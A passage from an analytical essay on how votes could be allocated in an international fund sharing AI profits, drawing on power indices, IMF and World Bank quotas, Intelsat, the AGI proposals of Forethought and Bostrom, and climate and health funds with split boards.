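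Thresholds are easier to change than votes, which usually depend on contributions or some other formula. Petróczy tested every threshold from 50 to 87 per cent on the votes of the IMF's 191 members and found that power came closest to vote share at 58 or 59 per cent. Even the small step from a simple majority to 58 per cent would make decisions harder to pass, since the share of possible coalitions able to pass one would fall from about half to 26 per cent.

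### Penrose and the square root of population

Penrose wanted a fair way to weight countries by population in the UN General Assembly. Citizens affect what their government does, and their government affects what the assembly does. Penrose asked how much power each government would need for every citizen, whatever their country, to have the same chance of changing the final result.

One person's vote decides a national ballot only if everyone else splits evenly. If *n* people vote independently and each is as likely to vote yes as no, the chance of this is about √(2/(π*n*)), or roughly 1 in 1,250 in a country of one million voters and 1 in 2,500 in a country of four million. A citizen of the larger country has half the chance of deciding the ballot, so that country needs twice the power in the assembly to give its citizens equal influence, even though it has four times as many voters. A country's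 power should therefore rise with the square root of its population. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would have about twice the power under this rule.

The argument for square-root weights depends on people making up their minds independently. In *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012) extended it from yes-or-no questions to choices along a scale, such as how large a subsidy should be. They again found that square-root weights are fair if people's opinions vary independently. If people in the same country tend to agree and countries differ, fair weights are close to proportional to population.

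Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption against American and European elections and rejected it. If votes were independent coin tosses, each side would get between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent in nearly every election with a million voters, but real results vary more widely. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, not to its square root. They concluded that weights proportional to population are basically fair and that square-root weights give people in large countries too little power.

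Their conclusion is probably the better guide for votes on who pays into an AI fund and who receives money from it, because people in the same country would share an interest in the outcome. Politicians have also shown little enthusiasm for Penrose's rule. Machover reports that Poland was virtually isolated when it pressed for a version of the rule at an EU summit in June 2007.

### Objections to the indices

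Banzhaf's index treats every coalition as equally likely, but in practice some members are more likely to vote together than others. Suppose A and B always vote together. Under a simple majority their 60 votes decide everything, and C and D have no power at all instead of 16.7 per cent each. The result for the fund with 200 small members depends even more on how members vote. If the small members vote independently, they nearly always split close to evenly and leave the big member to decide, which is why the big member's index is 97.7 per cent. If they vote as a bloc, they have 80 per cent of the votes and the big member has no power.

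Leech replies that power indices are meant for designing institutions, not for predicting behaviour. A charter may last for decades, and its drafters can't know who will be allied with whom by the end. This is a good defence of using the index to compare rules, but it is weaker where some alliances are easy to foresee, as they would be between contributors and recipients in an AI fund. A founding conference would do better to calculate the index several times, with different members voting as blocs each time.

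The indices also do not account for who sets the agenda. Suppose the four members must choose one project by simple majority. A prefers a computing centre, then teacher training, then cash for households. B and C prefer training, then cash, then the centre. D prefers cash, then the centre, then training. The centre beats training by 55 votes to 45, training beats cash by 85 to 15, and cash beats the centre by 60 to 40.

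A chair who holds a vote between two projects and then sets the winner against the third can get any result, as long as members vote for what they prefer. The project left out of the first vote always wins, so starting with the centre against training leads to cash. The members' swings are the same whatever the order. Procedure can matter a great deal in practice too. Petróczy cites a 2021 paper by Kurz, Mayer and Napel on electing the IMF's managing director, in which the choice of voting method often shifted influence more than changes to the votes did. Staff who control a fund's agenda would have influence that no index measures.

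Almost all international organisations have formal voting rules in their charters, but many often decide by consensus (Lockwood Payton, 2010). Formal votes are rare at the IMF and the World Bank. Counting swings, the cases in which a member's vote would change the result, may seem pointless in such bodies.

Leech answers that members bargain knowing roughly what would happen if the chair called a vote, so the chair doesn't have to call one. He compares this with companies, where large shareholders influence managers even though contested ballots are unusual. In the example, the minutes could record a consensus whether or not the three contributors need D's consent. If decisions need 85 per cent, they can settle a budget among themselves and offer D nothing. If they need D's consent, they have to offer it something.

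This reply is convincing about rules, and governments seem to believe it, since they fight over vote shares in bodies that seldom vote. It is less convincing as an argument that the Banzhaf percentages measure bargaining strength. D's 50 per cent under the consent rule doesn't mean that D could get half of what it asked for, because bargaining also depends on who can wait longer. A recipient whose clinics will run out of money next month can't hold out as long as a contributor that keeps its money during the talks.

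## Votes in proportion to money paid in or shares owned

Recipients can rarely afford to hold out in a negotiation, and at the largest international lenders they don't have many votes either. The IMF and the World Bank give most votes to the members that put in the most capital, much as companies do with shareholders. Contributors to an AI fund would probably ask for the same. Their argument goes roughly like this:

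1. Members that pay more into a body lose more when it wastes money.
2. Governments won't pay large sums into a body they can't control.
3. Payers who control a body keep its lending sound, which helps borrowers too.
4. So votes should follow money.

All three premises are partly true of a bank that lends money its members have guaranteed. They are less true of a fund that gives money away, and even less true of a body that owns shares in AI companies.

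### Loss, control and sound lending

The World Bank's main lending arm is the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), which lends to middle-income countries and to poorer ones that can repay. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) explains that 94 per cent of the capital its members have promised is callable, which means it is a guarantee that members would have to pay only if the bank couldn't meet its own debts. The bank borrows most of what it lends, and raised nearly $50 billion from bonds in fiscal 2026, according to the World Bank's *Business Overview*. The richest shareholders therefore carry a real but remote risk, since the bank has never had to call the capital.

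Borrowers carry a more ordinary risk, since a government that borrows $100 million for a dam owes the money with interest even if the dam never works. If members earn votes by risking a loss, borrowers have a claim to some too.

A donor to a grant fund has already given its money, so it loses nothing more if a grant is wasted. The people the grant was meant to help lose instead, such as those who would have used a new clinic. In a fund financed by company pledges, governments might have paid nothing, and bad investments would reduce payments to future recipients. If votes should go to those who stand to lose from bad decisions, recipients would then get most of them.

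The claim that governments won't pay without control has stronger support. Governments do pay dues to the UN, where each state has one vote in the General Assembly, but the sums are small. Druschke and Nievas put mandatory contributions at about 0.014 per cent of world GDP in 2020–24, half of it for peacekeeping, which the Security Council controls. The United States also won a cap on dues that in practice has limited only its own. The $488 billion windfall payment worked out earlier would be 0.18 per cent of world product, 13 times as large a share. Equal votes seem compatible with modest, capped dues, but nobody has tried them with sums that large.

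Contributors can also have some control without voting on how the money is spent. A government that can stop paying already has considerable influence. A company or state that had bound itself to pay for decades would lose that influence, so it would have reason to want protection in the voting rules. A veto over increases in its own dues would protect it without letting it choose who gets the money.

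The payers' record on sound lending at the IBRD looks good, since the credit agencies give the bank their top rating. But the World Bank's *IBRD Information Statement FY25* attributes the bank's financial strength partly to its borrowers' record of repaying. The rating also keeps borrowers' interest rates low, so they would have a reason to protect it even if they held most of the votes, though governments in trouble might well care more about getting their next loan.

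### How the IMF and the World Bank count votes

Each IMF member has a quota. According to the *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (IMF, 2026), the quota fixes how much the member must pay in, determines most of its votes, guides how much it can borrow, and sets its share when the IMF issues special drawing rights, a reserve asset. These functions conflict. For example, a country that expects to need a loan wants a large quota, whether or not it can afford one.

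A formula agreed in 2008 guides IMF quotas, though governments still negotiate the actual figures. GDP counts for 50 per cent, openness to trade and finance for 30, the variability of a country's external flows for 15, and its reserves for 5. The IMF then raises the total to the power 0.95, which narrows the gaps between countries slightly, so a country with 100 times another's raw score has about 79 times the other's calculated quota.

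Basic votes make up 5.5 per cent of all IMF votes and are split equally among the 191 members, which gives each about 0.029 per cent. The other 94.5 per cent are allocated in proportion to quotas. The United States holds 17.42 per cent of quotas and 16.49 per cent of votes, according to the Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. Its quota gives it 94.5 per cent of 17.42, or 16.46 per cent of all votes, and its basic votes add 0.03. A member with almost no quota would have about 1/570 of the American share of votes.

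Major decisions, such as changing quotas or the charter, need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block them alone. Druschke and Nievas find that high-income countries together hold about 70 per cent, enough to pass any ordinary decision, including a loan, against every other member. The remaining members could block an 85 per cent decision if they voted together, so the high threshold protects them too, but it also makes it hard to change the rules that gave them 30 per cent.

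The IBRD works in a similar way. Members share 5.55 per cent of the votes equally, and a formula guides the rest, with GDP counting for 80 per cent and contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries for 20. The United States has 15.79 per cent of the votes, Japan 7 and China 5.85. Approving a project takes 50 per cent of the votes and amending the charter takes 85, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*. The United States can therefore block an amendment on its own, but not a loan. Members raised the amendment threshold from 80 per cent in 1989, when the American share was falling, which preserved the American veto.

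The Bank has also used another method at its guarantee arm. There, parity votes top up the votes that come with shares, so that two categories of members have equal power regardless of how much capital each has put in (Bretton Woods Project, *The World Bank Shareholding Review*, 2025). Contributors evidently can accept a system other than votes by money, at least in a smaller body.

### Reform since 2019

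Members review IMF quotas at least every five years. In 2019 they ended a review without shifting any votes towards countries such as China and Brazil, a change the United States opposed, according to The Express Tribune's *IMF sidesteps clash with US over funding*. In December 2023 they agreed to raise every quota by 50 per cent, which leaves each member's share unchanged. In return, members would cut the credit lines that some of them provide to the IMF.

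Even this increase has stalled. It takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of quotas consent, and the American government needs approval from Congress. The IMF lists the American quota as 82,994 million special drawing rights, so a 50 per cent increase would be about $56 billion at July 2026 rates, before counting the smaller credit line. In May 2026, after several earlier deadlines had passed, the IMF's board extended the deadline for consent to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In mid-October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still working to get approval (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

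Developing countries want the increase completed even though it wouldn't raise their share of the votes. In *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2025), the G-24, a group of developing countries, urged members to complete it and noted that they were late with proposals for redistributing quotas, which were due by June 2025. The Diriyah principles, which ministers endorsed in April 2026, are the closest members have come to progress. Members agreed to work on a new formula, to better reflect countries' positions in the world economy, and to protect the poorest. They also agreed to avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review, so a member whose economy grew very fast because of AI would wait a long time for its votes to catch up.

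The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) compares members' actual shares of the World Bank's IBRD with what the Bank's formula would give them, and finds 45 countries under-represented and 144 over-represented. The formula favours large economies, so following it strictly would take votes from many small members. The Bank protects the smallest poor countries from such losses.

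Officials considered 17 options. Issuing new shares needed 75 per cent of the votes and fell short, as in 2020. Vestergaard and Wade, who study the Bank's governance, also point out that each existing shareholder has the right to buy enough of any new shares to keep its proportion, so any shareholder can in effect refuse to be diluted.

Another option would have raised basic votes from 5.55 to 8 per cent of the total, a change that needed 85 per cent of the votes to pass. Based on the published vote shares, the 25 low-income countries would have gone from about 2 per cent of the votes to 2.3, and the United States from 15.8 to 15.4, which was enough to keep its veto. The proposal still failed, and the Development Committee doesn't name the members that refused. Members did agree on training for board officials, five more places on a secondment scheme, extra analysts for the most crowded offices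 and a working group on low-income countries, none of which changed vote shares or added to the overall budget. The next review is due in 2030.

This record gives little reason to accept bad terms now and count on correcting them later. Founding shares tend to last when a rule change needs the consent of the member that would lose from it. An AI fund would probably have more trouble than the IMF has had, because nobody knows which countries will earn the most from AI in ten years.

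### IDA, where the money is a gift

The International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, approved $39.9 billion of projects in fiscal 2025, nearly as much as the IBRD's $40.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Countries qualify if income per head is below $1,335 or if they aren't creditworthy. Druschke and Nievas describe most of its loans as grants in practice, so repayments can't keep it going and donors have to refill it regularly.

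Votes at IDA also depend on contributions, but the United States has only 9.52 per cent of them, against nearly 16 per cent at the IBRD. American influence is probably not much smaller than at the IBRD, because donor officials negotiate IDA's policies along with the money at each replenishment, every three years, and a government that dislikes the result can pledge less next time.

Gifts to IDA are also supposed to earn donors votes at the IBRD, where such gifts make up a fifth of the formula. Members have not acted on the formula in either of the last two reviews, so generous donors have gained few votes this way.

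The $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed would resemble IDA, and its donors would have influence even with few votes because they could withhold pledges. A body that owned AI company shares would get its income from dividends, so formal votes would matter much more. AI-leading states could quite easily accept a small vote share in a fund like IDA and still refuse the same share in a body with its own income.

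### What votes cost, and where the money goes

Druschke and Nievas, of the Paris School of Economics, collected data on who pays, who votes and who receives money in more than 60 international bodies between 1920 and 2024. They find that 1 per cent of the votes in the IMF costs countries in the poorest fifth about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs countries in the richest fifth.

The IMF charges every country the same number of dollars for each vote that comes with a quota, but that sum is a heavier burden on a smaller economy. If 1 per cent of the votes cost $5 billion, that would be 25 per cent of a year's output for a $20 billion economy and 0.25 per cent for a $2 trillion one, though a member can still draw on part of its quota payment. This difference in burden helps to explain why votes are concentrated in rich countries. By one estimate, a citizen of a rich country has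 about 14 times the voting power of a citizen of a poorer one.

A country may be unable to afford votes even after it has been offered them. During the World Bank's review, board members warned that tight budgets might keep some countries from paying for shares already allocated to them under a 2018 agreement. An AI body that sold votes would have the same problem, because the countries with the least AI income would be the least able to buy votes on how that income is shared.

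Druschke and Nievas also find that IBRD and IMF money went disproportionately to developing countries aligned with the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. They call a country aligned if it ranks in the top quarter by number of cooperation agreements with the group over five years. Aligned countries received about 70 per cent of IBRD money and had 52 per cent of the developing world's population and 48 per cent of its GDP. At the IMF, they received 67 per cent of lending and had 6 per cent of population and 3 per cent of GDP. In the UN, about 20 per cent of money went to countries aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council, which was much closer to those countries' share of population and GDP.

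The IMF gap is the largest but perhaps not the most informative. The IMF lends to countries in financial crisis, so a few very large loans can dominate its total. The IBRD lends to many countries all the time, so its smaller gap is harder to attribute to a few emergencies.

The pattern could have other explanations. Governments may sign agreements with the G7 because they hope for loans, or lenders may favour aligned countries for another reason, such as better-run ministries that prepare better projects. To reduce this problem, Druschke and Nievas compared each country with itself over time. They also tracked money before and after elections that changed the government, and compared countries with and without such a turnover. The association held in these tests, but they still ask readers to treat it as a systematic pattern and not as strict proof of cause.

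Their explanation for that association is that votes for money let large contributors steer funds to friends. The data fit this explanation well, but they can't isolate the effect of the voting rule, because the UN and the IMF differ in much more than their voting rules. The UN runs refugee camps and peacekeeping missions, and the UN comparison uses a different group of powerful states, including Russia and China.

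The explanation is plausible enough to affect the design of an AI fund. If the danger comes from using the same votes to decide who pays and who receives, the founders could weight votes by contribution for financial matters and fix the division of money by a formula in the charter. Large contributors would still influence the formula at the start, but under scrutiny.

### Intelsat, where votes followed use

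The best-known plan to share ownership of AI development is modeled on Intelsat, the body that governments founded in 1964 to run a worldwide communications satellite system. The United States was well ahead of its partners in the technology. Its member in Intelsat, COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, held the largest share and managed the system.

Members set the first shares from forecasts of international telephone traffic, and votes matched shares. COMSAT had 61 per cent. Later members could together take up to 17 per cent of the total, which would reduce every existing share in proportion, so COMSAT's share could not fall below 50.6 per cent. Important decisions needed COMSAT's votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members, so COMSAT could block any proposal but needed the support of a partner or two to pass an important one.

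European governments disliked having the largest owner as manager, and the founders had already agreed to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, in force from 1973, each member invested in proportion to its actual use of the satellites. As traffic grew elsewhere, the American share fell to around a quarter by the mid-1980s and around a fifth by the late 1990s. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the agreement of all but three board members, whatever their shares. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision without at least three other board members. COMSAT's contract to manage the system ended in 1979, and Intelsat's own staff took over.

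The partners had gained real control of Intelsat, but the United States, with a fifth of the votes, kept a great deal of leverage because it controlled a market that Intelsat needed. In 1984 the Reagan administration opened the way for private American satellite systems to compete with Intelsat. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the American market if it didn't privatise by a deadline. Members had been discussing privatisation themselves, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

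Basing votes on AI use would suit AI-lagging states far better than basing them on investment, since these states mostly use AI and don't build it. India, for example, might gain votes every year as its use grew, without buying a share. An AI-leading state would therefore find the rule hard to accept unless it thought its own use would stay higher than other states'.

### Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

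*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a group of governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later.

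The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Half of that would be split equally among them and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

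Votes are proportional to shares owned, and ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The United States can therefore decide any ordinary vote alone, so its Banzhaf index is 100 per cent. The other shareholders own 48 per cent between them, but their votes cannot change the result.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so any four founders can block a decision. The table assumes that all equity carries votes and that the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent evenly.

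| Members voting together | Equity | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | can pass or block | can only block |
| Four smaller founders | 7.5% | can't pass or block | can only block |
| All eight smaller founders | 15% | can't pass or block | can only block |
| All other countries | 33% | can't pass or block | can't pass or block |

Four countries with 7.5 per cent of the equity can thus stop the United States from choosing the AI's values, releasing a model's weights or amending the treaty. This veto costs the partners much less than buying a third of the project would.

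The last row is less encouraging. The nine founders have 67 per cent, just over two thirds, so if they all agree, the rest of the world can't stop them, even if other governments have bought every share on sale. Other governments would have influence only when a founder dissented and the remaining founders needed their votes to reach two thirds.

If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only the remaining 77 points of equity could carry votes, and the American 52 points would be 67.5 per cent of those votes. The United States would then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, and the founders' requirement would be the only check. The main proposal includes the founders' requirement, but the draft treaty attached to it requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. A negotiator for Canada or the Netherlands would want the founders' requirement added to the treaty.

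AI-lagging states would receive an income but have little say over it. If every country were in good standing, India would get about 0.9 per cent of the equity and Tuvalu about 0.03 per cent. Board seats go to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, so neither would get one this way. Deciding whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty are both major decisions, so the founders could cut off one country's share, or change the 10 per cent, without asking any of the recipients. Dividend policy is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could presumably keep reinvesting the profits and postpone the payments.

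Forethought concedes that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks a broader one would not be feasible. Its proposal gives the United States a majority for the same reason. Giving 10 per cent to everyone else and a veto to any four allies is a large improvement on the obvious alternative, a project the United States runs alone.

The partners would have protections beyond their votes. Half of the computing power would sit outside the United States, every founder's leaders could shut the data centres down, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. If the United States ignored a vote, its allies could use these physical controls to respond. Countries outside the founding group would have no such controls.

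Forethought would make the first arrangement temporary, as Intelsat did, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the shares of Intelsat's partners rose automatically as their traffic grew, and some partners were learning to build satellites. Members of the AGI project would promise not to train frontier models outside it without approval, and their shares would not change with use. The United States might need them less at the second negotiation than at the first.

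### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather leave AI in companies whose shares people, pension funds and governments anywhere could buy. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more such corporations, with a possible limit of about 20 per cent of the shares for any one foreign country. The host government, probably that of the United States, could still regulate the company and even halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes.

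Foreign states would get votes by buying shares, and nobody would receive free votes, such as basic votes or Forethought's 10 per cent. Bostrom would also allow classes of shares with different numbers of votes, and gives 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share as an illustration. With those numbers, the owners of 1,001 of the 1,000-vote shares could outvote the owners of a million one-vote shares. Bostrom hopes that votes as well as profits would be spread widely, but the structure would let a very small group keep control.

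Bostrom's defence is that the realistic alternatives are worse. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares has a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised the project and gave every American an equal stake, the figure would be about 0.96, because nearly 96 per cent of humanity would have nothing. This is a fair argument against nationalisation, but a much weaker one against a body that reserved shares for poor countries, though Bostrom thinks such a body would struggle to win over those who now hold power and money.

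He admits that people in low-income countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. Most could not afford to. Senator Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half of the large AI companies implies that all of them are worth $14 trillion. At that price, ten per cent would cost $1.4 trillion, and Guterres's entire proposed fund would buy about 0.02 per cent.

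Governments with large savings, such as Norway or Saudi Arabia, could do well under this model and might readily accept it. For countries without savings, the money would have to come from taxes on AI profits. Bostrom expects ordinary taxes to continue and counts them in the model's favour. But a promise against punitive taxes would make a later windfall levy harder, and the Sanders bill is the sort of seizure he wants to rule out. A government that wanted both open investment and an international fund would do better to write the fund's claim into law before the shares went on sale, so that the share price reflected it.

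## Boards that divide seats between contributors and recipients

Some international funds divide board seats or votes between contributors and recipients, and a decision needs support from both groups. This stops contributors from spending the money in ways that most recipients oppose and recipients from voting themselves grants on their own.

### Seven funds compared

The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as the Montreal Protocol requires. The Global Environment Facility pays for projects under several environmental treaties. The Adaptation Fund, the Green Climate Fund and the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage serve the UN climate treaties, and the last pays for harm that climate change has already done. The Global Fund and the Pandemic Fund pay for health programs.

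| Fund | Voting seats | Who fills them | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund (1991) | 14 | 7 developing countries, 7 others | Consensus, then two thirds of members voting, with a majority on each side |
| Global Environment Facility (1994) | 32 | 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, 2 from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | Consensus, then 60% of participating states and 60% of money contributed |
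| Global Fund (2002) | 20 | 10 in a donor group, 10 in an implementer group | Consensus, then two thirds of each group |
| Adaptation Fund (2007) | 16 | 2 from each of the UN's five regional groups, 1 for small islands, 1 for the least developed countries, 2 more from developed and 2 more from developing countries | Consensus, then two thirds of members present |
| Green Climate Fund (2011) | 24 | 12 from developed countries, 12 from developing countries | Consensus, then (since 2019) four fifths of members voting, unless four from one side object |
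| Pandemic Fund (2022) | 21 | 9 contributing governments, 9 governments of eligible countries, 1 foundation, 2 civil society groups | Consensus as the norm |
| Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (2023) | 26 | 12 from developed countries, 14 from developing countries | Consensus, then four fifths of members voting |

The size of the required majority often matters more than which side has more seats. *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage and guidance to the Fund* (UNFCCC, 2026), a booklet of UN climate convention decisions, reprints the fund's founding rules, which give developing countries 14 of the 26 board seats. But passing a decision by vote takes four fifths of the votes, or 21 on a full board, so any six members can block it. On the Adaptation Fund's board, developing countries normally fill at least ten seats, one short of the 11 they would need to pass a decision alone.

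The rules also differ greatly in how hard it is to pass a decision. When every seat votes, Coleman's power to act (the share of possible vote combinations that pass a decision) is about 10 per cent for the Adaptation Fund, 9 per cent for the Multilateral Fund and 3 per cent for the Global Fund. For the two funds that require a four-fifths majority, it is around 0.1 per cent. These figures are useful only for ranking the rules, but they suggest that the newer climate funds depend heavily on members wanting to agree.

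### The Global Environment Facility's two counts

The Global Environment Facility began as a pilot programme inside the World Bank, and governments restructured it in 1994 to make its governance more democratic. Under its founding Instrument, as amended, its Council has 32 members, each representing a constituency, which is a country or group of countries that holds one seat (Global Environment Facility, 2023). The Council decides by consensus, but if all practicable efforts fail on a matter of substance, any member can require a formal vote.

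The proposal then needs a double majority, meaning support from 60 per cent of participating states and from states that have given 60 per cent of all contributions. Each Council member casts the votes of the countries in its constituency, and can split them if those countries disagree. The division of the 32 seats therefore does not directly affect a formal vote.

With 180 participants, which is close to the real number, a proposal would need 108 states on the first count, and 73 could block it. The few dozen states that provide nearly all the money fall well short of 108. Recipients could easily reach 108, but would fail the second count because they have contributed so little. Any group of contributors that has paid more than 40 per cent of the money can also block a proposal.

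The second count uses everything a state has ever paid in. Suppose states had contributed $20 billion in total and one of them had paid $4 billion, a 20 per cent share. If it stopped paying and the others added $5 billion, it would still have 16 per cent. This protects a contributor from losing its influence after one bad budget year, but it also leaves influence with governments that have lost interest in the Facility.

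Changing the Instrument is harder still. The Assembly of all participants has to agree by consensus, and the World Bank and two UN agencies then have to adopt the change.

An AI fund that copied the double majority would have to decide which country, if any, gets credit for money from companies. If a payment by an American firm under a Windfall Clause counted as an American contribution, the United States might hold more than 40 per cent of the second count and could block any decision even if its government had spent nothing. If company payments counted for no country, the second count might consist of a few small government donations. The Facility's rule offers little guidance because it was written on the assumption that states contribute.

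### The Global Fund's two groups

The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) give each of the 20 voting board members one vote and sort them into two groups of ten:

- The donor group has eight seats for donors, which in practice are governments, one for the private sector and one for private foundations.
- The implementer group has seven seats for developing countries, two for non-governmental organisations (one from a developing country and one from a developed country), and one for people affected by the diseases.

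If consensus fails, any voting member can call a vote. A motion needs two thirds of the donors present and two thirds of the implementers present, which is seven of ten in each group when everyone attends. A motion can therefore pass with 14 votes, seven from each group, but fail with 16 if only six come from implementers.

The seven developing-country members have just enough votes to carry the implementer group by themselves. Blocking a motion takes four votes, so the group's three non-state members can do it only if at least one government also dissents. In the donor group, the company and the foundation are in a weaker position because they need two dissenting governments.

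Each constituency chooses its own representative, normally for two years, under minimum standards that the board may set. The seat for affected communities goes to someone from a non-governmental organisation who lives with HIV, or who comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. Members represent their constituencies, but they must also act in good faith in the fund's best interests.

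Few climate funds go this far. The Green Climate Fund and the Loss and Damage fund let civil society groups attend as "active observers", who can speak but not vote. In March 2026 the Loss and Damage fund still paid travel costs for board members from developing countries but not for observers from those countries, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), a research project that tracks climate money.

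An AI fund could, for example, give seats to workers who had lost jobs to AI, though they would be harder to identify than people with HIV. A company seat would be more awkward than at the Global Fund, because AI developers might pay into the fund while selling computing power and software to its recipients. They would have useful knowledge, but also a financial interest in how the fund spent its money.

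The Global Fund's board can also pass a motion without a vote, on a "no-objection" basis, unless four members of either group object. But a motion to refuse funding fails only if four members of each group object, so implementers alone can't use this procedure to stop donors from turning down a grant.

Even the requirement for support from both groups has an exception. Under the Global Fund's (2026) paper on choosing its next executive director, the threshold drops in steps if the final candidate doesn't get two thirds of each group. It drops first to two thirds of the whole board with a simple majority in each group, then to two thirds of the whole board, and then to a simple majority of the whole board. At that last step, the ten donors and one implementer could appoint the director. The board approved these steps in advance so that nobody could judge them by which candidate they favoured.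 They are a sensible way to avoid a vacancy, but recipients should read such exceptions before relying on the main rule.

The Global Fund keeps donors and recipients equal as groups, but contributions also affect how seats are allocated among donors. Public donors outside a voting constituency share a non-voting seat if each has pledged at least $10 million in the current replenishment. Aidspan, a watchdog that followed the fund, reported that the donor group was working on thresholds for giving a donor its own seat, partly to encourage the largest donors to give more.

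### How IFAD gave up equal shares

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas, began in the 1970s with three groups instead of two. The industrial countries, the oil-exporting countries and the other developing countries each received 600 of its 1,800 votes. Any two groups together held two thirds of the votes, so the oil exporters and other developing countries could outvote the industrial countries.

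The industrial countries accepted a third of the votes at IFAD partly because the oil exporters were paying too. After the price rises of the 1970s the exporters had money to spare, and they provided more than two fifths of IFAD's first billion dollars. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, the exporters' contributions fell too, and the industrial countries had to provide most of the money while still holding a third of the votes. The other developing countries split their 600 votes equally, so none of them gained votes by giving more.

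In the 1990s IFAD's members agreed to tie new votes to new contributions. Since 1997 each replenishment has created additional votes, some divided equally among all members and the rest allocated according to what each has paid. IFAD still uses the old groups, now kept as lists of countries, to fill seats on its executive board.

The voting rule was based on the exporters' wealth, which came from one commodity and didn't last as long as the rule. An AI fund that gave fixed shares of votes to today's AI-leading states, other rich states and poor states could have the same problem if the profits moved to different countries. Recalculating the shares at every replenishment would help, though poor countries would then lose votes whenever rich ones contributed more.

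### Deadlock and delay

For years, each of the 24 members of the Green Climate Fund's divided board had an effective veto. The fund's founding text called for consensus and asked the board to write a procedure for when consensus failed, but the board hadn't written one. The United States used its veto to block a Chinese loan proposal, according to Climate Finance Advisory's *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019).

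The Green Climate Fund board's worst meeting was in July 2018. Members were due to consider nearly $1 billion of funding proposals but never discussed them, as Down To Earth's *Despite growing demand for climate fund, nations fail to agree* recounts. They disagreed over which policies had to be in place before the first formal replenishment could begin. The developing countries' co-chair was also absent, though insiders said in Devex's *At the UN's Green Climate Fund, the honeymoon is over* that people had made too much of the absence.

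Contributors then pressed for a voting rule. Bose (2019), in *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting*, traces the dispute to 2014, when developed countries wanted votes linked to contributions and developing countries refused. By 2019 developed countries were asking for any workable way to vote and made their contributions conditional on getting one.

Recipients disagreed among themselves. The Seychelles' representative argued that slow decisions did the most harm to vulnerable countries, while Saudi Arabia's representative opposed any kind of voting. Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* names Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran as the last holdouts.

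On 9 July 2019, the board agreed that a decision would pass with the support of four fifths of the members voting, unless at least four developed-country members or four developing-country members voted against it. Bose quotes a co-chair who called this a "double lock". The second condition adds very little. If all 24 members vote, a decision needs 20 votes, so any five opponents can block it. The second condition changes the result only when there are exactly four opponents, all from the same group.

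The co-chairs had first proposed requiring support from two thirds of the whole board and two thirds of each side. A decision could then have passed over eight opponents, if four came from each side. The adopted rule is much stricter, and members still need consensus to close the fund, change the voting procedures, or exclude particular developing countries from any type of finance. Liberia's member, speaking for the least developed countries, pointed out that these countries had one seat and so would need three allies to block a decision put to a vote.

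The board still argues, but it has generally kept approving money. In 2021 members disputed whether they had exhausted efforts to reach consensus, yet they approved $501.1 million for four projects at the same meeting, Third World Network reported. In 2023 the two sides finished a year of negotiations over the fund's strategy, according to Changemakr Asia's *After “sleepless nights”, governments strike deal on Green Climate Fund strategy*. The threat of a vote may have helped, although one bad meeting in 2018 is a weak baseline for comparison.

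A fund can divide its seats and still act quickly. The Global Fund approved its first grants within a few months of opening in 2002. Governments agreed to create the Loss and Damage fund in November 2022, but in March 2026 its first investments were still expected later that year. Some of this delay came from contributors. Developed countries didn't finish naming their board members until March 2024, after the deadline for the board's first meeting. Members also argued over several meetings about how many plane tickets the fund should buy, and in what class. At the end of 2025 they still hadn't agreed how to determine when consensus had failed, so the co-chairs made that judgement in the meantime.

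### Does parity make a fund legitimate?

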